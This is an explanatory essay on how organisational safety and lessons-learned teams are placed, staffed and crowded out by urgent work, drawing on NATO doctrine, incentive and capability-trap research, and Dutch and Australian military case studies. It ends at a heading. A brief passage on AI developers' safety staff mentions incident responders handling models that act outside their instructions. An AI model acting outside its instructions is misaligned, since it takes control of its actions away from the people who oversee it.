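# Internal safety and lessons-learned teams: their position, staffing and mandate

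## What safety and lessons-learned teams do

Organisations that do dangerous work usually employ some people who work slightly apart from it. A hospital has patient-safety staff, a bank has risk managers, an army has officers who gather experience from its operations, and a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence has researchers who study how its systems could cause harm. Most of these people belong to one of two kinds of team. A safety team finds, assesses and reduces the risks of its own organisation's work. A lessons-learned team collects experience, analyses it and follows up until practice has changed.

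A safety team tries to prevent harm before it happens. Its members work out how a tank could rupture or how a patient could get the wrong drug, and they argue for barriers to prevent it. Their value is hard to demonstrate because when they succeed, the harm doesn't occur. A lessons-learned team studies past events, such as accidents, near misses and unexpected successes, and produces visible changes such as rewritten procedures or new training courses. The two jobs overlap, and a small organisation may well give both to one person.

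Armies have long done lessons-learned work, but mostly for the length of a campaign. According to *The Military as a Learning Organisation*, German, American and British forces built learning processes during the world wars and dropped them when the campaigns ended, and permanent ones appeared in NATO countries only from the early 2000s. NATO opened its Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon in 2002. The centre's manual, *The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022), describes a process in enough detail to follow stage by stage, and JALLC also offers the manual to organisations outside NATO. The directive behind it dates from 2018, and JALLC still cited it in its *Calling Letter* (2025) to the headquarters it trains.

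### One incident, from report to changed practice

In an invented example, a soldier breaks her leg on a hillside during a multinational exercise. Her unit radios for a helicopter and gives its latitude as 45 degrees 12 minutes. The dispatcher types in 45.12, but twelve minutes is a fifth of a degree, so the correct figure is 45.20. The helicopter lands about nine kilometres too far south, and the soldier waits an extra fifty minutes.

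NATO's process often begins before any such incident, when a commander names the subjects they want lessons on. Staff may then write a collection plan that sets out who will gather what, when and where. JALLC tells staff to also record problems that aren't on the commander's list, which might include medical evacuation.

The next stage is the observation, a short factual account of a gap between what people expected and what happened. Someone who was there has to supply it, because the lessons-learned officer was probably at headquarters at the time, and the people who do a job are often the only ones who know that something in it went wrong. If a pilot complains to a friend but doesn't fill in the form, the process never begins. The form has a title and four fields: what happened, why it happened, the root cause, and what someone should do about it.

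An officer then screens the entry against a checklist that excludes opinions. The checklist also excludes simple errors by one person, because the process exists to repair systems. The helicopter case could easily fail on this second criterion. An entry worded "the dispatcher mistyped the position" looks like a simple error and goes into the archive of rejected observations. To go forward, the entry needs to describe the flaw in the system, for example "two units used different coordinate formats and nothing in the procedure caught it".

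The team has the most control over the analysis stage. One technique on JALLC's list is to ask "why" five times. The helicopter was late because it flew to the wrong place. It flew there because the dispatcher read minutes as decimals. The dispatcher did so because the request form has a box marked "position" with no stated format. The form has no stated format because a higher headquarters designed it for units that all wrote positions the same way. With advice from a pilot and a medical planner, the officer proposes a remedial action, which is to print the format on the form and have dispatchers read each position back over the radio. The officer must also identify the tasking authority, NATO's term for whoever has the power to order the change. That authority is outside the officer's own command because the form belongs to the higher headquarters.

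The officer's leaders must then endorse the result. Once they do, the case becomes a lesson identified, and the team has little further control over it. If the tasking authority approves the lesson, it names an "action body" to carry out the remedy and commits the resources. If it only "notes" the lesson, staff record the reason and archive the case, and the process ends.

If the higher headquarters approves, its medical branch, as the action body, writes a plan with milestones, redesigns the form and retrains the dispatchers. The lessons-learned staff only track progress and report it to the commander, who has to press the medical branch if it falls behind. JALLC's list of common pitfalls at this stage includes roundabout procedures, poorly written observations, and a shortage of staff or resources, especially for long and complex plans.

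Validation comes next and tests whether the remedy fixed the original problem. At the following exercise, dispatchers handle twenty requests from mixed units, and a specialist from outside the medical branch compares each position sent with the one the helicopter flew to. The case becomes a lesson learned if all twenty helicopters land in the right place, but it returns to an earlier stage if positions go wrong again because some crews still carry the old form. The team also needs exercise planners to make room for the test.

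Sharing is the final step, although JALLC wants staff to share information throughout the process. NATO has a common online portal for this. Other headquarters still have to search the portal and use what they find, and reports written mainly for the participants in the last exercise tend to go unused.

### Lessons identified and lessons learned

A lesson identified is an unfixed problem with a known cause, a proposed remedy and someone named to carry it out. It becomes a lesson learned when someone has carried out the remedy and shown that it works. In everyday speech people call both "lessons learned", so an organisation can publish a long list under that title without having changed anything.

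NATO's definitions don't always require validation. In the 2022 handbook, a lesson learned is an improvement that validation has confirmed "when necessary". JALLC's web page *Lessons Learned* defines the term more loosely, as a lesson whose remedy someone has approved and implemented. By that wording, the helicopter case could count as learned once the new form was in use, even if dispatchers still misread positions. The definition of a lesson identified has also changed. In the second edition of *The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2011), a lesson identified had to name the body that would carry out the remedy. Under the 2022 definition, it must name the authority that would order the remedy, though the portal entry still has a field for a recommended action body. The older wording is more demanding, since a remedy with a sponsor but nobody to do the work is unlikely to happen.

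The gap between the two kinds of lesson is a current problem for NATO. In *Key Issues and Trends 2026* (2026), an April factsheet, JALLC reported that NATO captures and shares lessons effectively, but that there is less evidence of lessons leading consistently to concrete action. In some cases follow-up was limited or absent. The finding carries some weight because it is an admission by the body that supports the process. JALLC's analysts had extracted 141 issues and trends from selected reports and narrowed them to nine. However, they were looking for recurring shortfalls, so their work doesn't show what share of all lessons stall. The full report, which contains the nine issues, is on a classified network.

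Some scholars doubt that formal processes achieve much. Theo Farrell has argued that they reinforce existing routines, and Adam Grissom has argued that they help only with gathering information. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* cites contrary research by Raphael Marcus on the Israeli armed forces, where adaptations made in the field did reach doctrine and training. The 2026 findings seem to fit a position between these views, since NATO's process works for collecting lessons but does not reliably lead to change.

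### Running, advising and checking

That unreliability has a lot to do with who holds power. The people who run operations answer for results and control the aircraft, the money and the right to give orders, while lessons-learned staff control none of these. JALLC said in 2011 that it can make recommendations to NATO's senior commanders, but that they are free to ignore them. The lessons-learned officer also gains nothing personally from a better evacuation form, and only the dispatchers' superiors can make the dispatchers change.

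Staff outside the operating chain may advise or check. An adviser helps operating staff work better and needs their trust. A checker, such as an internal auditor, tests whether controls work and reports to someone above the managers concerned. Many safety teams do some of both, which can be awkward because people confide less in a colleague who might report them.

Four things fix the position of any such team. The table applies them to the lessons-learned officer in JALLC's handbook.

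| Element | What it settles | NATO's lessons-learned officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who sets the team's tasks and judges its members' careers | Ideally works directly for the headquarters' chief of staff |
| Budget | Who pays for the team and for the remedies it proposes | Has to rely on the tasking authority to fund remedies |
| Access | Which records, people and systems the team may see | Can read the shared portal, except for entries that other headquarters keep internal |
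| Stop authority | What the team may halt or delay | Has no such power in the process |

Research on management gives this list some support. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* draws on it to name three things that let a team of senior managers get lessons implemented: control over scarce resources, a central place in information networks, and formal authority in the hierarchy. These match budget, access and reporting line fairly well. The power to stop an operation is missing, which is reasonable because a lessons-learned team mostly deals with events that are over. For a safety team, that power may matter more than the other three, because some operations, such as a rocket launch, can't be reversed once they have begun.

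A team can have some of the four elements without the others. It may report to the chief executive but still depend on each department's willingness to share data. A team with the formal right to halt a launch may also depend on that launch's manager for next year's budget.

### Safety teams at AI developers

AI developers employ several kinds of safety staff. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and how to detect when it does not. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Safeguards staff build the filters and monitors that block harmful requests and answers once a product is in use. Incident responders handle the problems that still occur, such as criminals using a chatbot for fraud or a model acting outside its instructions. Of these groups,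 incident responders come closest to doing the work of a lessons-learned team, provided that someone makes sure each case leads to a change in practice.

Companies divide this work differently. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research listed an alignment team, a Safety Systems group with several sub-teams, a Preparedness team and a Model Policy team at OpenAI, plus two oversight bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. The list is rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud splits the work between a team for its Qwen models and the wider company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades nine AI companies. The index also credits OpenAI with reporting regularly on its disruption of malicious uses, and records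 no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards where they find them, according to AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025). Safety staff are hard to distinguish from product staff. Arb Research found that at most of the large developers, the teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training also do much of the everyday alignment work. The same adjustment can make a model both more useful and less harmful. Someone whose main job is to get the product ready is not strictly a member of a safety team, even if they do a lot of safety work.

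### Three weaknesses

A team can have a good position on paper and still get little done. One reason is that managers use safety or lessons-learned staff for operational work outside their mandate. Another is understaffing, where posts stay vacant or the duty goes to someone who already has an operational job, which armies call being "double-hatted". NATO builds some dual roles into its system, with each division's point of contact for lessons learned doing that work as a "secondary/collateral function", in JALLC's words. A third reason is short postings. Military members of a lessons review team typically move to another job every two to three years, so *The Military as a Learning Organisation* recommends adding civilians or reservists in permanent posts.

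These weaknesses could make one another worse. In the helicopter example, the higher headquarters might be short of a planner before the next exercise and borrow its lessons-learned officer for four months. Nobody then follows up with the medical branch, and the new form stays in draft. At the end of the year the lessons office has few finished cases to show, so a commander looking for savings leaves its second post empty. The remaining officer covers both jobs and moves on the following summer. The successor inherits forty open entries, does not know why the form mattered, and lacks the standing to refuse when the planners want to borrow someone again.

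The story is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. In *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality*, Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm (2025) describe a Dutch army mission in which a habit of immediate action led short-staffed commanders to leave lessons-learned posts empty or combine them with other jobs, while six-month rotations made everyone think in the shorter term. When defence budgets shrink, lessons-learned organisations often take more than their share of the cuts, according to *The Military as a Learning Organisation*. Neither finding proves that the whole loop works as described. If it does, filling the empty post would help very little as long as the planners could still borrow whoever filled it.

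## Why urgent work displaces prevention and learning

The planners in the helicopter example have understandable reasons for borrowing the lessons-learned officer. Their exercise has a fixed date, and their superiors will see at once if it goes badly. If the medical branch leaves the new form in draft, months may pass before anyone notices. Competent, well-meaning managers make this choice repeatedly. Economic research on how rewards shift workers' effort between tasks helps explain why, as does management research on how organisations under pressure use up the time they need for improvement.

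### Rewards for work that managers can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer (the "principal") and a worker (the "agent") who has several tasks. Suppose there are two. The worker puts effort t₁ into operational work and effort t₂ into prevention. The employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the worker bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), such as fatigue. The employer can't observe effort directly and sees only an imperfect measure of the operational work:

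x₁ = t₁ + ε₁

Here ε₁ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ₁². Prevention has no usable measure at all. The employer pays a wage

w = α₁x₁ + β

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ is the reward for each unit of measured performance. Because the measure contains error, a high α₁ makes the worker's income fluctuate, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. If r stands for the strength of the dislike, the compensation comes to ½rα₁²σ₁². The best α₁ for the two of them together is the one that maximises

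B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα₁²σ₁²

given that the worker will then divide their effort in whatever way suits them best.

If an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, the worker's fatigue depends only on the total hours, t₁ + t₂. One more hour earns the worker α₁ in operational work and nothing in prevention, so if α₁ is above zero, the worker spends every hour on operational work. A higher salary doesn't change this, since the worker receives it either way.

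Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward. Up to that amount, a worker on a fixed salary doesn't mind how the hours are divided between tasks and will follow the employer's wishes. If the whole job is worthless without some of the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form pays a salary and no bonus (α₁ = 0). This holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk and the employer can measure the operational work well. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead, and the model supports this concern.

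If the two tasks compete less completely, and the worker still does some of each, the best reward for operational work is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive, and the reward for operational work should fall as prevention becomes more valuable. If operational work makes prevention easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the reward should rise instead.

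An employer can also divide the tasks between people. In a second model, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks. They show that each task should belong to only one worker, and that the tasks should be grouped by how easily the employer can measure them. One worker takes the hardest to measure, with weak rewards and a lighter load, while the other takes the easiest to measure, with strong rewards. The employer can then pay well for operational results without drawing anyone away from prevention, which supports having a separate safety team over dual roles.

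The authors call this second model a first pass. It assumes that an employer can group tasks freely, although the same worker often controls both the quantity and the quality of what they make, and it leaves out job rotation. The evidence they cite comes from work quite different from accident prevention. For example, consistent with the theory, electronics firms tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

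### The specialist's manager

A separate job protects prevention only if the person who assigns the specialist's hours wants prevention done. In the model that person is the employer, who benefits from both tasks. In a large organisation it is usually a middle manager, whose own superiors can measure some of the manager's tasks but not others. A manager whose career depends on launch dates or output gains more when the specialist spends an hour on operations than on prevention.

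The specialist's fixed salary makes the problem worse, because people who earn the same whatever they do tend to follow instructions. This is useful when the instructions come from someone who cares about both tasks, but it leaves the specialist with no financial reason to resist a manager who is rewarded for only one. This inference goes beyond the formal results, though it needs no new assumption about how people respond to rewards.

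There is some field evidence that managers are in this position. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews with 56 people connected with two improvement programmes in the electronics division of a large American carmaker. Line supervisors had to meet daily output targets, and it was not unusual for vice-presidents to look at the performance of individual machines. One executive said that spending unbudgeted money on improvement was difficult even when it was right in the long run, because a boss can easily tell whether a manager has met the budget.

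Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can also protect a hard-to-measure task by restricting the alternatives. They show that an employer should forbid more private business during working hours, such as personal phone calls, when the main job is hard to measure and reward. They also show that an activity's value is a poor guide to whether the employer should forbid it, because some activities are worth a lot in small amounts but tempt people to spend far too long on them. Urgent operational work seems to fit that description. The parallel isn't exact, because the forbidden activities in the model benefit only the worker, while operational work benefits the employer too. Still, the reasoning supports protected time, and it suggests that the rule must come from someone above the manager who is tempted to break it.

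### The capability trap

Rewards explain why a manager would borrow a specialist once. The theory in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) explains why the borrowing tends to grow. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, two management researchers at MIT, drew it from more than a dozen company case studies. In the theory, the performance of any process depends on the time people spend working and on the process's "capability", roughly the usable output from each hour. Capability builds slowly through improvement and erodes without maintenance.

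When performance falls below target, four feedback loops come into play:

- Work harder: managers press people to put in more hours. Output rises at once and the gap closes.
- Work smarter: people look for the causes of poor performance and remove them. This also closes the gap, but it can take months for a simple process and years for a complex one such as product development.
- Shortcuts: once people have no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises again, because capability doesn't fall immediately.
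- Reinvestment: capability eventually does fall, so the gap reopens and people take still more time from improvement. The same loop can also run in the helpful direction, when better capability frees time for further improvement.

Shortcuts and reinvestment together make up the capability trap. In simulations of the trap, a team that works harder does better for a while and then does worse than when it started, while a team that shifts hours into improvement does worse at first but ends up permanently better off. A manager who looks only at the first few months will therefore choose the wrong approach.

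Managers may not correct this mistake with experience. Suppose a manager presses staff for six more productive hours a week each, and they find two by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, three times the real increase in effort, and concludes that people had been slacking. When output slips months later, the manager applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. Promotions can entrench the error, because companies in the trap reward people who rescue failing projects, and those people later choose the next generation of managers. The article's title comes from an engineer at a car company who was describing this reward pattern.

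Their 2002 study adds four reasons why people favor repairing faults over preventing them. Faulty products pile up on the floor, while the causes of the faults are often invisible. The benefits of prevention come late. They are also uncertain, and most people prefer a sure gain. Finally, a faulty product represents money already spent, which managers want to recover by fixing it.

#### Evidence from companies

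The chemical company Du Pont is a clear example of urgent work diverting staff from prevention. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than its industry's leading companies, while its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of decline back to cost cuts in the 1970s. Broken equipment had to be repaired, so managers cut planned maintenance instead. Breakdowns increased, and managers moved mechanics from planned maintenance to repairs, which led to more breakdowns and more repair work every year.

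A team at Du Pont built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which staff ran an imaginary plant. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with an average of 5% at 23 comparable plants. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants in the programme and rose by 7% at the comparison plants. The article doesn't explain how plants came to join, so the better-run ones may have joined first. One member of the team warned that managers would take people away as soon as the problems declined, and company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's growth.

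BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers accepted because they had seen it happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the routine burning-off of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. The programme may not account for all of the improvement, because BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, and the staff who stayed had a strong reason to save it.

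At the carmaker in Repenning and Sterman's 2002 study, the same executive led two programmes. The first cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The second tried to improve product development, partly through a "bookshelf" where engineers would record designs and technologies for others to reuse, in effect a lessons-learned system. Engineers under deadline pressure skipped the recording to save time on their own projects, so the bookshelf held almost nothing when the first projects needed it. None of the engineers interviewed thought this second programme had materially changed their job.

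Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. The factories saw results within months and could put the time they saved into further improvement, while a development project took more than three years. They expect the trap to be most likely where improvement is slow to show results, many other things change in the meantime, and people have little slack. Two programmes in one company are too few to establish this, and the evidence on the second is mostly people's recollections. But all three conditions are common where safety teams work.

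*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) applies a similar cycle to organisations that learn from incidents, and distinguishes this slow process from the faster one in which events overwhelm people.

### Overload

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) studies the faster process. One case is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crew of one aircraft faced a diversion, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and unclear radio messages. None of these was very unusual, but the crew's communication and judgement deteriorated as the problems accumulated, and the captain began his take-off without clearance.

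In the authors' model, interruptions arrive at some rate and join a pile of unresolved ones. Stress depends on how fast people need to work compared with their normal speed:

stress = (unresolved interruptions / time available to resolve them) / normal rate of resolution

A little stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain point it makes them slower and more prone to error. Unfinished work then piles up, which adds stress and slows them further, so the system has a tipping point. In two simulations, the rate of incoming work rises for one minute and then returns to normal. The team recovers from a 100% rise, but after a 120% rise its performance collapses permanently. A much smaller shock can tip a team that already works near its limit. Greater variation in workload is also dangerous, even if the average stays the same.

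The results depend on the inverted U-shaped curve that links stress to performance. Psychologists first derived the curve from experiments with mice and electric shocks, and they still dispute how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning restrict their model to interruptions that people know how to handle and must resolve to survive, physically or socially, usually within minutes or hours. They leave out the task that the interruptions displace, so the model is only an analogy for a safety team whose work builds up over months. However, a temporary surge can also do permanent damage through the capability trap, even if no one becomes stressed or makes more mistakes.

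### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A safety team has five people and 200 hours a week. Each incident takes 10 hours, and the team handles incidents before anything else. If there are N incidents a week, the time left for prevention is

P = 200 − 10N

Without prevention, incidents would grow by 2% a week, perhaps because the organisation keeps adding new equipment. Each hour of prevention reduces that growth by 0.02 percentage points:

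weekly growth in N = 2% − 0.02% × P

| Incidents a week | Hours on incidents | Hours on prevention | Weekly change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 110 | −0.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 11 | 110 | 90 | +0.2% |
| 15 | 150 | 50 | +1.0% |
| 20 | 200 | 0 | +2.0% |

Ten incidents a week is the tipping point. A team that starts with nine slowly reduces the number, halving it in about 120 weeks, while a team that starts with eleven reaches twenty after about 87 weeks and then has no time for prevention. The growth is hard to see early on because going from eleven to twelve takes about 31 weeks, while going from nineteen to twenty takes less than three.

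A sixth person raises the total to 240 hours and moves the tipping point to fourteen incidents, where 100 hours again remain for prevention. With eleven incidents, the team now has 130 hours for prevention, and the number of incidents falls by 0.6% a week. But if managers borrow 40 hours a week for operational work, the tipping point drops back to ten and incidents start rising again.

#### A temporary surge

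The five-person team in the earlier example has nine incidents a week. If an outside event temporarily adds six more a week, these take up 60 hours, so weekly prevention time drops from 110 hours to 50 and the underlying number of incidents begins to grow by 1% a week. If the surge lasts eight weeks, the team ends it with about 9.8 underlying incidents a week and recovers slowly. If it lasts sixteen weeks, the team ends it with about 10.8, and incidents keep rising even though the outside event is over.

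Borrowing the team's time has the same effect as a surge in urgent work. If a manager takes 60 hours a week from the team for a project, eight weeks does no lasting damage, but sixteen weeks pushes the team past the tipping point. The manager probably won't connect the loan with the incidents a year later.

#### Protected time and its price

Suppose the team has eleven incidents a week and senior managers guarantee it 120 hours a week for prevention. The remaining 80 hours cover only eight incidents. Operational staff have to spend 30 hours a week handling the other three or leave them waiting. The prevention work reduces incidents by 0.4% a week. They drop below ten after 24 weeks and reach eight after about 80, when the team can handle every incident itself and still spend 120 hours on prevention.

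By that time operational staff have contributed about 1,140 hours, or roughly 29 weeks of one person's work. Without the guarantee, the team would be facing about 18 incidents a week and falling further behind. A guarantee of 100 hours would be too small to reduce incidents. It would hold them at eleven a week, and operations would have to supply ten hours every week indefinitely.

Real teams have more options than this one. They can leave minor incidents alone, and they can do the most useful preventive work first, so later hours of prevention probably achieve less than earlier ones. Prevention also takes time to work, so the burden on operations would probably be greater before any benefit appeared. The case for protected time also assumes that the team's work prevents incidents. If it doesn't, protecting the team's hours only leaves operations short of staff.

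### When borrowing specialists makes sense

In some emergencies, managers should borrow safety staff. Repenning and Sterman accept that when a production line serving an important customer stops, the manager should get it running, using overtime if necessary. They object to what usually happens afterwards, when nobody makes up the lost improvement time and the emergency effort becomes routine.

The overload model gives a stronger reason for investigators to help with urgent work. When people face too many familiar problems, stopping to question their assumptions slows them down, and Rudolph and Repenning's simulations show that this can hasten collapse. Much of the advice on handling crises recommends such questioning, which is sensible when the problem is unfamiliar. Extra people move an overloaded team further from its tipping point, although they also need coordination, so capacity grows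 more slowly than headcount. An investigator who joins the response for a day may therefore do more good than one who stays at a desk analysing causes, but this is an inference from the simulations, which didn't test lending safety specialists.

An organisation can also reduce the load. Rudolph and Repenning discuss a night on an aircraft carrier when several aircraft with mechanical trouble were waiting to land. Controllers sent the one in the worst condition to an airfield on the mainland. It ran out of fuel on the way and the crew ejected unhurt. The navy lost an aircraft worth at least $38 million, but the others landed safely, and Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may have prevented a worse disaster. Most organisations could shed work much more cheaply by postponing an exercise or a product launch.

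Operational work can also make specialists better at their own jobs. The lessons-learned officer in the helicopter example had to rely on the people who were on the hillside. At the carmaker, staff who wanted to know which steps added value to a product had to walk through the factory and ask about each one. Du Pont found that its plants needed to run the game with their own people, who had experience of the site and legitimacy with colleagues. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ can be negative, meaning that work on one task makes further work on the other easier, at least for the first few hours. These examples support regular contact with operations, but they don't show that specialists need to fill operational posts for months. For example, an officer who spends four months scheduling vehicles for an exercise will learn little about medical evacuation.

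So a useful loan draws on the specialist's knowledge or teaches them something they need for their own work. It is also short compared with the time the team can spare, which was somewhere between eight and sixteen weeks in the example. It has an end date, and the organisation gives back the lost hours afterwards so that even short loans don't add up.

A manager who borrows safety staff during a crisis is badly placed to judge how long to keep them. Everest climbers often agree on a turnaround time before they set out, because lack of oxygen and the closeness of the summit impair judgement. Rudolph and Repenning recommend a similar rule for overload, made in calm conditions and followed without debate. For a safety team, the equivalent would be a limit on the length of any loan, with extensions approved by someone who is not judged on the operation's output.

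A safety team can use its own records to tell when lending staff to operations during emergencies has become harmful. The backlog of preventive work and unfinished lessons should stop growing once the emergency ends. If it keeps growing, or if a new emergency arrives every few months, operations probably needs more staff of its own.

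## Vacant posts, added duties and protected time

Limits on lending staff to other work protect prevention only if the team has staff to lend. In many organisations, the lessons-learned post is vacant or belongs to an officer who already has a full workload. The Dutch army's experience in Mali shows how commanders come to leave such posts empty, and an audit of the Australian forces quantifies the unfinished work.

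### The Dutch army in Mali

Dyson and colleagues studied why an army with money and motivation had adopted NATO's lessons-learned process on paper but made little use of it. They interviewed people ranging from non-commissioned officers and captains to generals and ministry officials, sorted the answers into themes, and discussed their interpretation with interviewees. The study is part of a larger project with 71 interviews in Estonia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, according to a University of Greenwich blog post. One of the three authors is a serving Dutch officer. The interviews are good evidence of how officers saw their own choices, but they can't establish how many posts were empty or for how long.

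The Dutch defence ministry set up a Lessons-Learned Branch in 2005 and gave it a process modelled on NATO's. Units kept to their existing way of learning, in which experienced soldiers told their successors what they knew, and few of the units' successful adaptations went through the branch.

In 2014 the Netherlands took a leading part in a new intelligence unit within MINUSMA, the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Mali. The All-Sources Intelligence Fusion Unit (ASIFU) was supposed to analyse the country's politics, economy and society as well as military threats. Dutch forces had done similar work in Afghanistan under NATO and had served with the UN in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. ASIFU's designers made little use of that UN experience. Several officers said, "We forgot how to work with the UN". The unit's analysts struggled to cooperate with UN civilians, and African and Western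 contingents wanted different things from the unit. At the end of 2017 ASIFU merged into the mission's ordinary intelligence staff.

The mission had roles for lessons-learned staff officers, who could have collected experiences as they happened. Commanders who were short of people left these roles unfilled or added them to other jobs. The process therefore had too few staff to seek out lessons and relied mainly on commanders' reports. One senior officer said that none of the Dutch staff officers they knew had been interviewed about Mali. The army had deployed hundreds of staff officers over the years, but by this officer's account only a few had ever been asked about their experiences.

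That is one person's estimate, but the gap matters because commanders often don't know what their staff know, as in the helicopter example. All the senior officers in the study thought decision-makers were working from incomplete information.

Commanders doubted that their reports had any effect. All eight Dutch commanders in the study said that units handed over to each other diligently but that the institution responded poorly. One didn't know whether anyone at headquarters or the ministry read the report he had to file at the end of his rotation or paid attention to it. Another had seen no change in nine years, across the missions in Afghanistan and Mali. In the last phase of the Mali mission, people had almost no motivation left to fill in lessons-learned reports.

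These doubts most affect officers with a dual role. Dyson and colleagues point out that such an officer can easily justify putting off the lessons work if they expect nobody later in the process to act.

### Why the posts stayed empty

Dyson and colleagues attribute understaffing to "practices", meaning the things that officers routinely did and expected of one another, and don't treat it as a separate cause of poor learning. They accept that the Netherlands cut its defence budget after the 2008 financial crisis and that commanders could take only a limited number of people to Mali.

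One of these was the habit of immediate action. A commander who was one person short would naturally fill the job that would show results before the six-month rotation ended. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which evaluated the Mali mission independently, warned that the forces' can-do attitude becomes a weakness when they rely on it too much, because it only partly makes up for poor institutional learning.

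Promotion rules also discouraged work on lessons. Leading a mission was an important step in an officer's career, but those who judged promotion applications ignored whether the applicant had contributed to the lessons-learned process. Some commanders wanted large, visible operations that had little to do with the mission's needs. According to one experienced officer, the head of ASIFU had realised that it was "sexier" and better for his career to write analyses for the Dutch head of the mission than for the UN force commander. This is a second-hand account of another man's motives. If it is accurate, career incentives drew the unit's analysts away from their intended work, just as they drew commanders away from lessons.

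Officers also distrusted the formal process. Remedies were slow and often went unseen, and people who submitted observations got no feedback and had no part in assessing them. The branch's officers feared "showing all our laundry" to outsiders and shared very few lessons with JALLC, which could have helped them. JALLC's training team, meanwhile, waited to be invited.

Together, these findings suggest a loop. If a post is empty, nobody follows up on reports. Officers see no results and stop writing them, which gives the next commander even less reason to fill the post. The research doesn't describe the loop in these terms, but it resembles the capability trap and would explain why the problem persisted from one rotation to the next.

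There is some support for the view that scarcity wasn't the whole story, because parts of the same armed forces learned well:

- Staff who observed and evaluated training moved between units, checked quickly whether people were applying lessons, and called the right people together to fix problems.
- Helicopter maintenance teams took lessons-learned training and built their own database and process, although the central branch had trouble connecting with it.
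- A ministry official with a background in naval flying said that lessons-learned work came naturally. In that official's field, reviews are a normal part of flying and careers reward people who share what they know.

These examples don't settle the matter. Aviators and mechanics may take lessons seriously because an overlooked fault can kill them within days, whatever the promotion rules are. The researchers also asked people about a mission they knew had gone badly, which can make earlier choices look worse than they seemed at the time. A stronger test, which the study did not include, would be to give commanders extra people and see where they assign them. The lessons-learned posts should fill up if scarcity is the cause, whereas most of the extra people will go to operations if the cause is habits and promotion rules.

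It also does not show that empty posts caused ASIFU to fail. The unit suffered from strained Dutch resources too, and from disagreements about what kind of intelligence the mission needed.

### Lessons teams in the Australian forces

*The Australian Defence Force's Mechanisms for Learning from Operational Activities* (2011), a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), gives the counts that the Dutch interviews lack. An Australian Senate committee had asked for an audit of how the forces learned from peacekeeping, and the auditors widened it to all operations and exercises. They examined documents and databases and talked to staff.

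The forces had about 57,000 permanent uniformed personnel. Roughly 30 people, plus 16 part-time reservists, worked in the lessons teams for which the audit gives numbers.

| Team | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Army, Adaptive Warfare Cell | 6, plus 16 part-time reservists | Lessons for troops about to deploy |
| Army, Knowledge Management Section | 3 | Lessons for training |
| Army, Centre for Army Lessons | 11 | Long-term development of the army |
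| Navy, Fleet Operational Knowledge Exploitation Cell | 3 (its predecessor had 8) | Exercises and tests of ships and equipment |
| Air force, Capability Evaluation | 2 | Exercises and support for a lessons database |
| Joint operations headquarters, evaluation cell | 4 to 6 | Operations involving more than one service |

The army had the most staff, and ANAO judged its lessons systems the most developed. The air force had the fewest staff, and its approach was the least developed. Staffing may not explain the difference, because the army also provided most of the units on operations and so had more to learn from and a stronger reason to learn. Even with the most staff, the army had taken formal action on lessons about training in only one case that the auditors found, and nobody had yet checked whether that change worked.

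The smallest teams could do little more than keep the system running. The air force's two evaluators spent most of their time helping units use a database, and between 2007 and the audit they did limited evaluations of five exercises. They proposed an evaluation plan for every exercise, but the air force didn't adopt the idea. With only two people, the team had no capacity to look for patterns across many exercises, which is one of the main reasons to have a central team.

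In 2005 the navy complained that it kept repeating mistakes because its planners didn't use past lessons systematically. Even so, around the time of the audit it replaced its eight-person analysis centre with a team of three. The old centre had been working on standard measures of how well ships perform their tasks, and it was unclear who would continue that work.

#### Staff moved to "higher priority positions"

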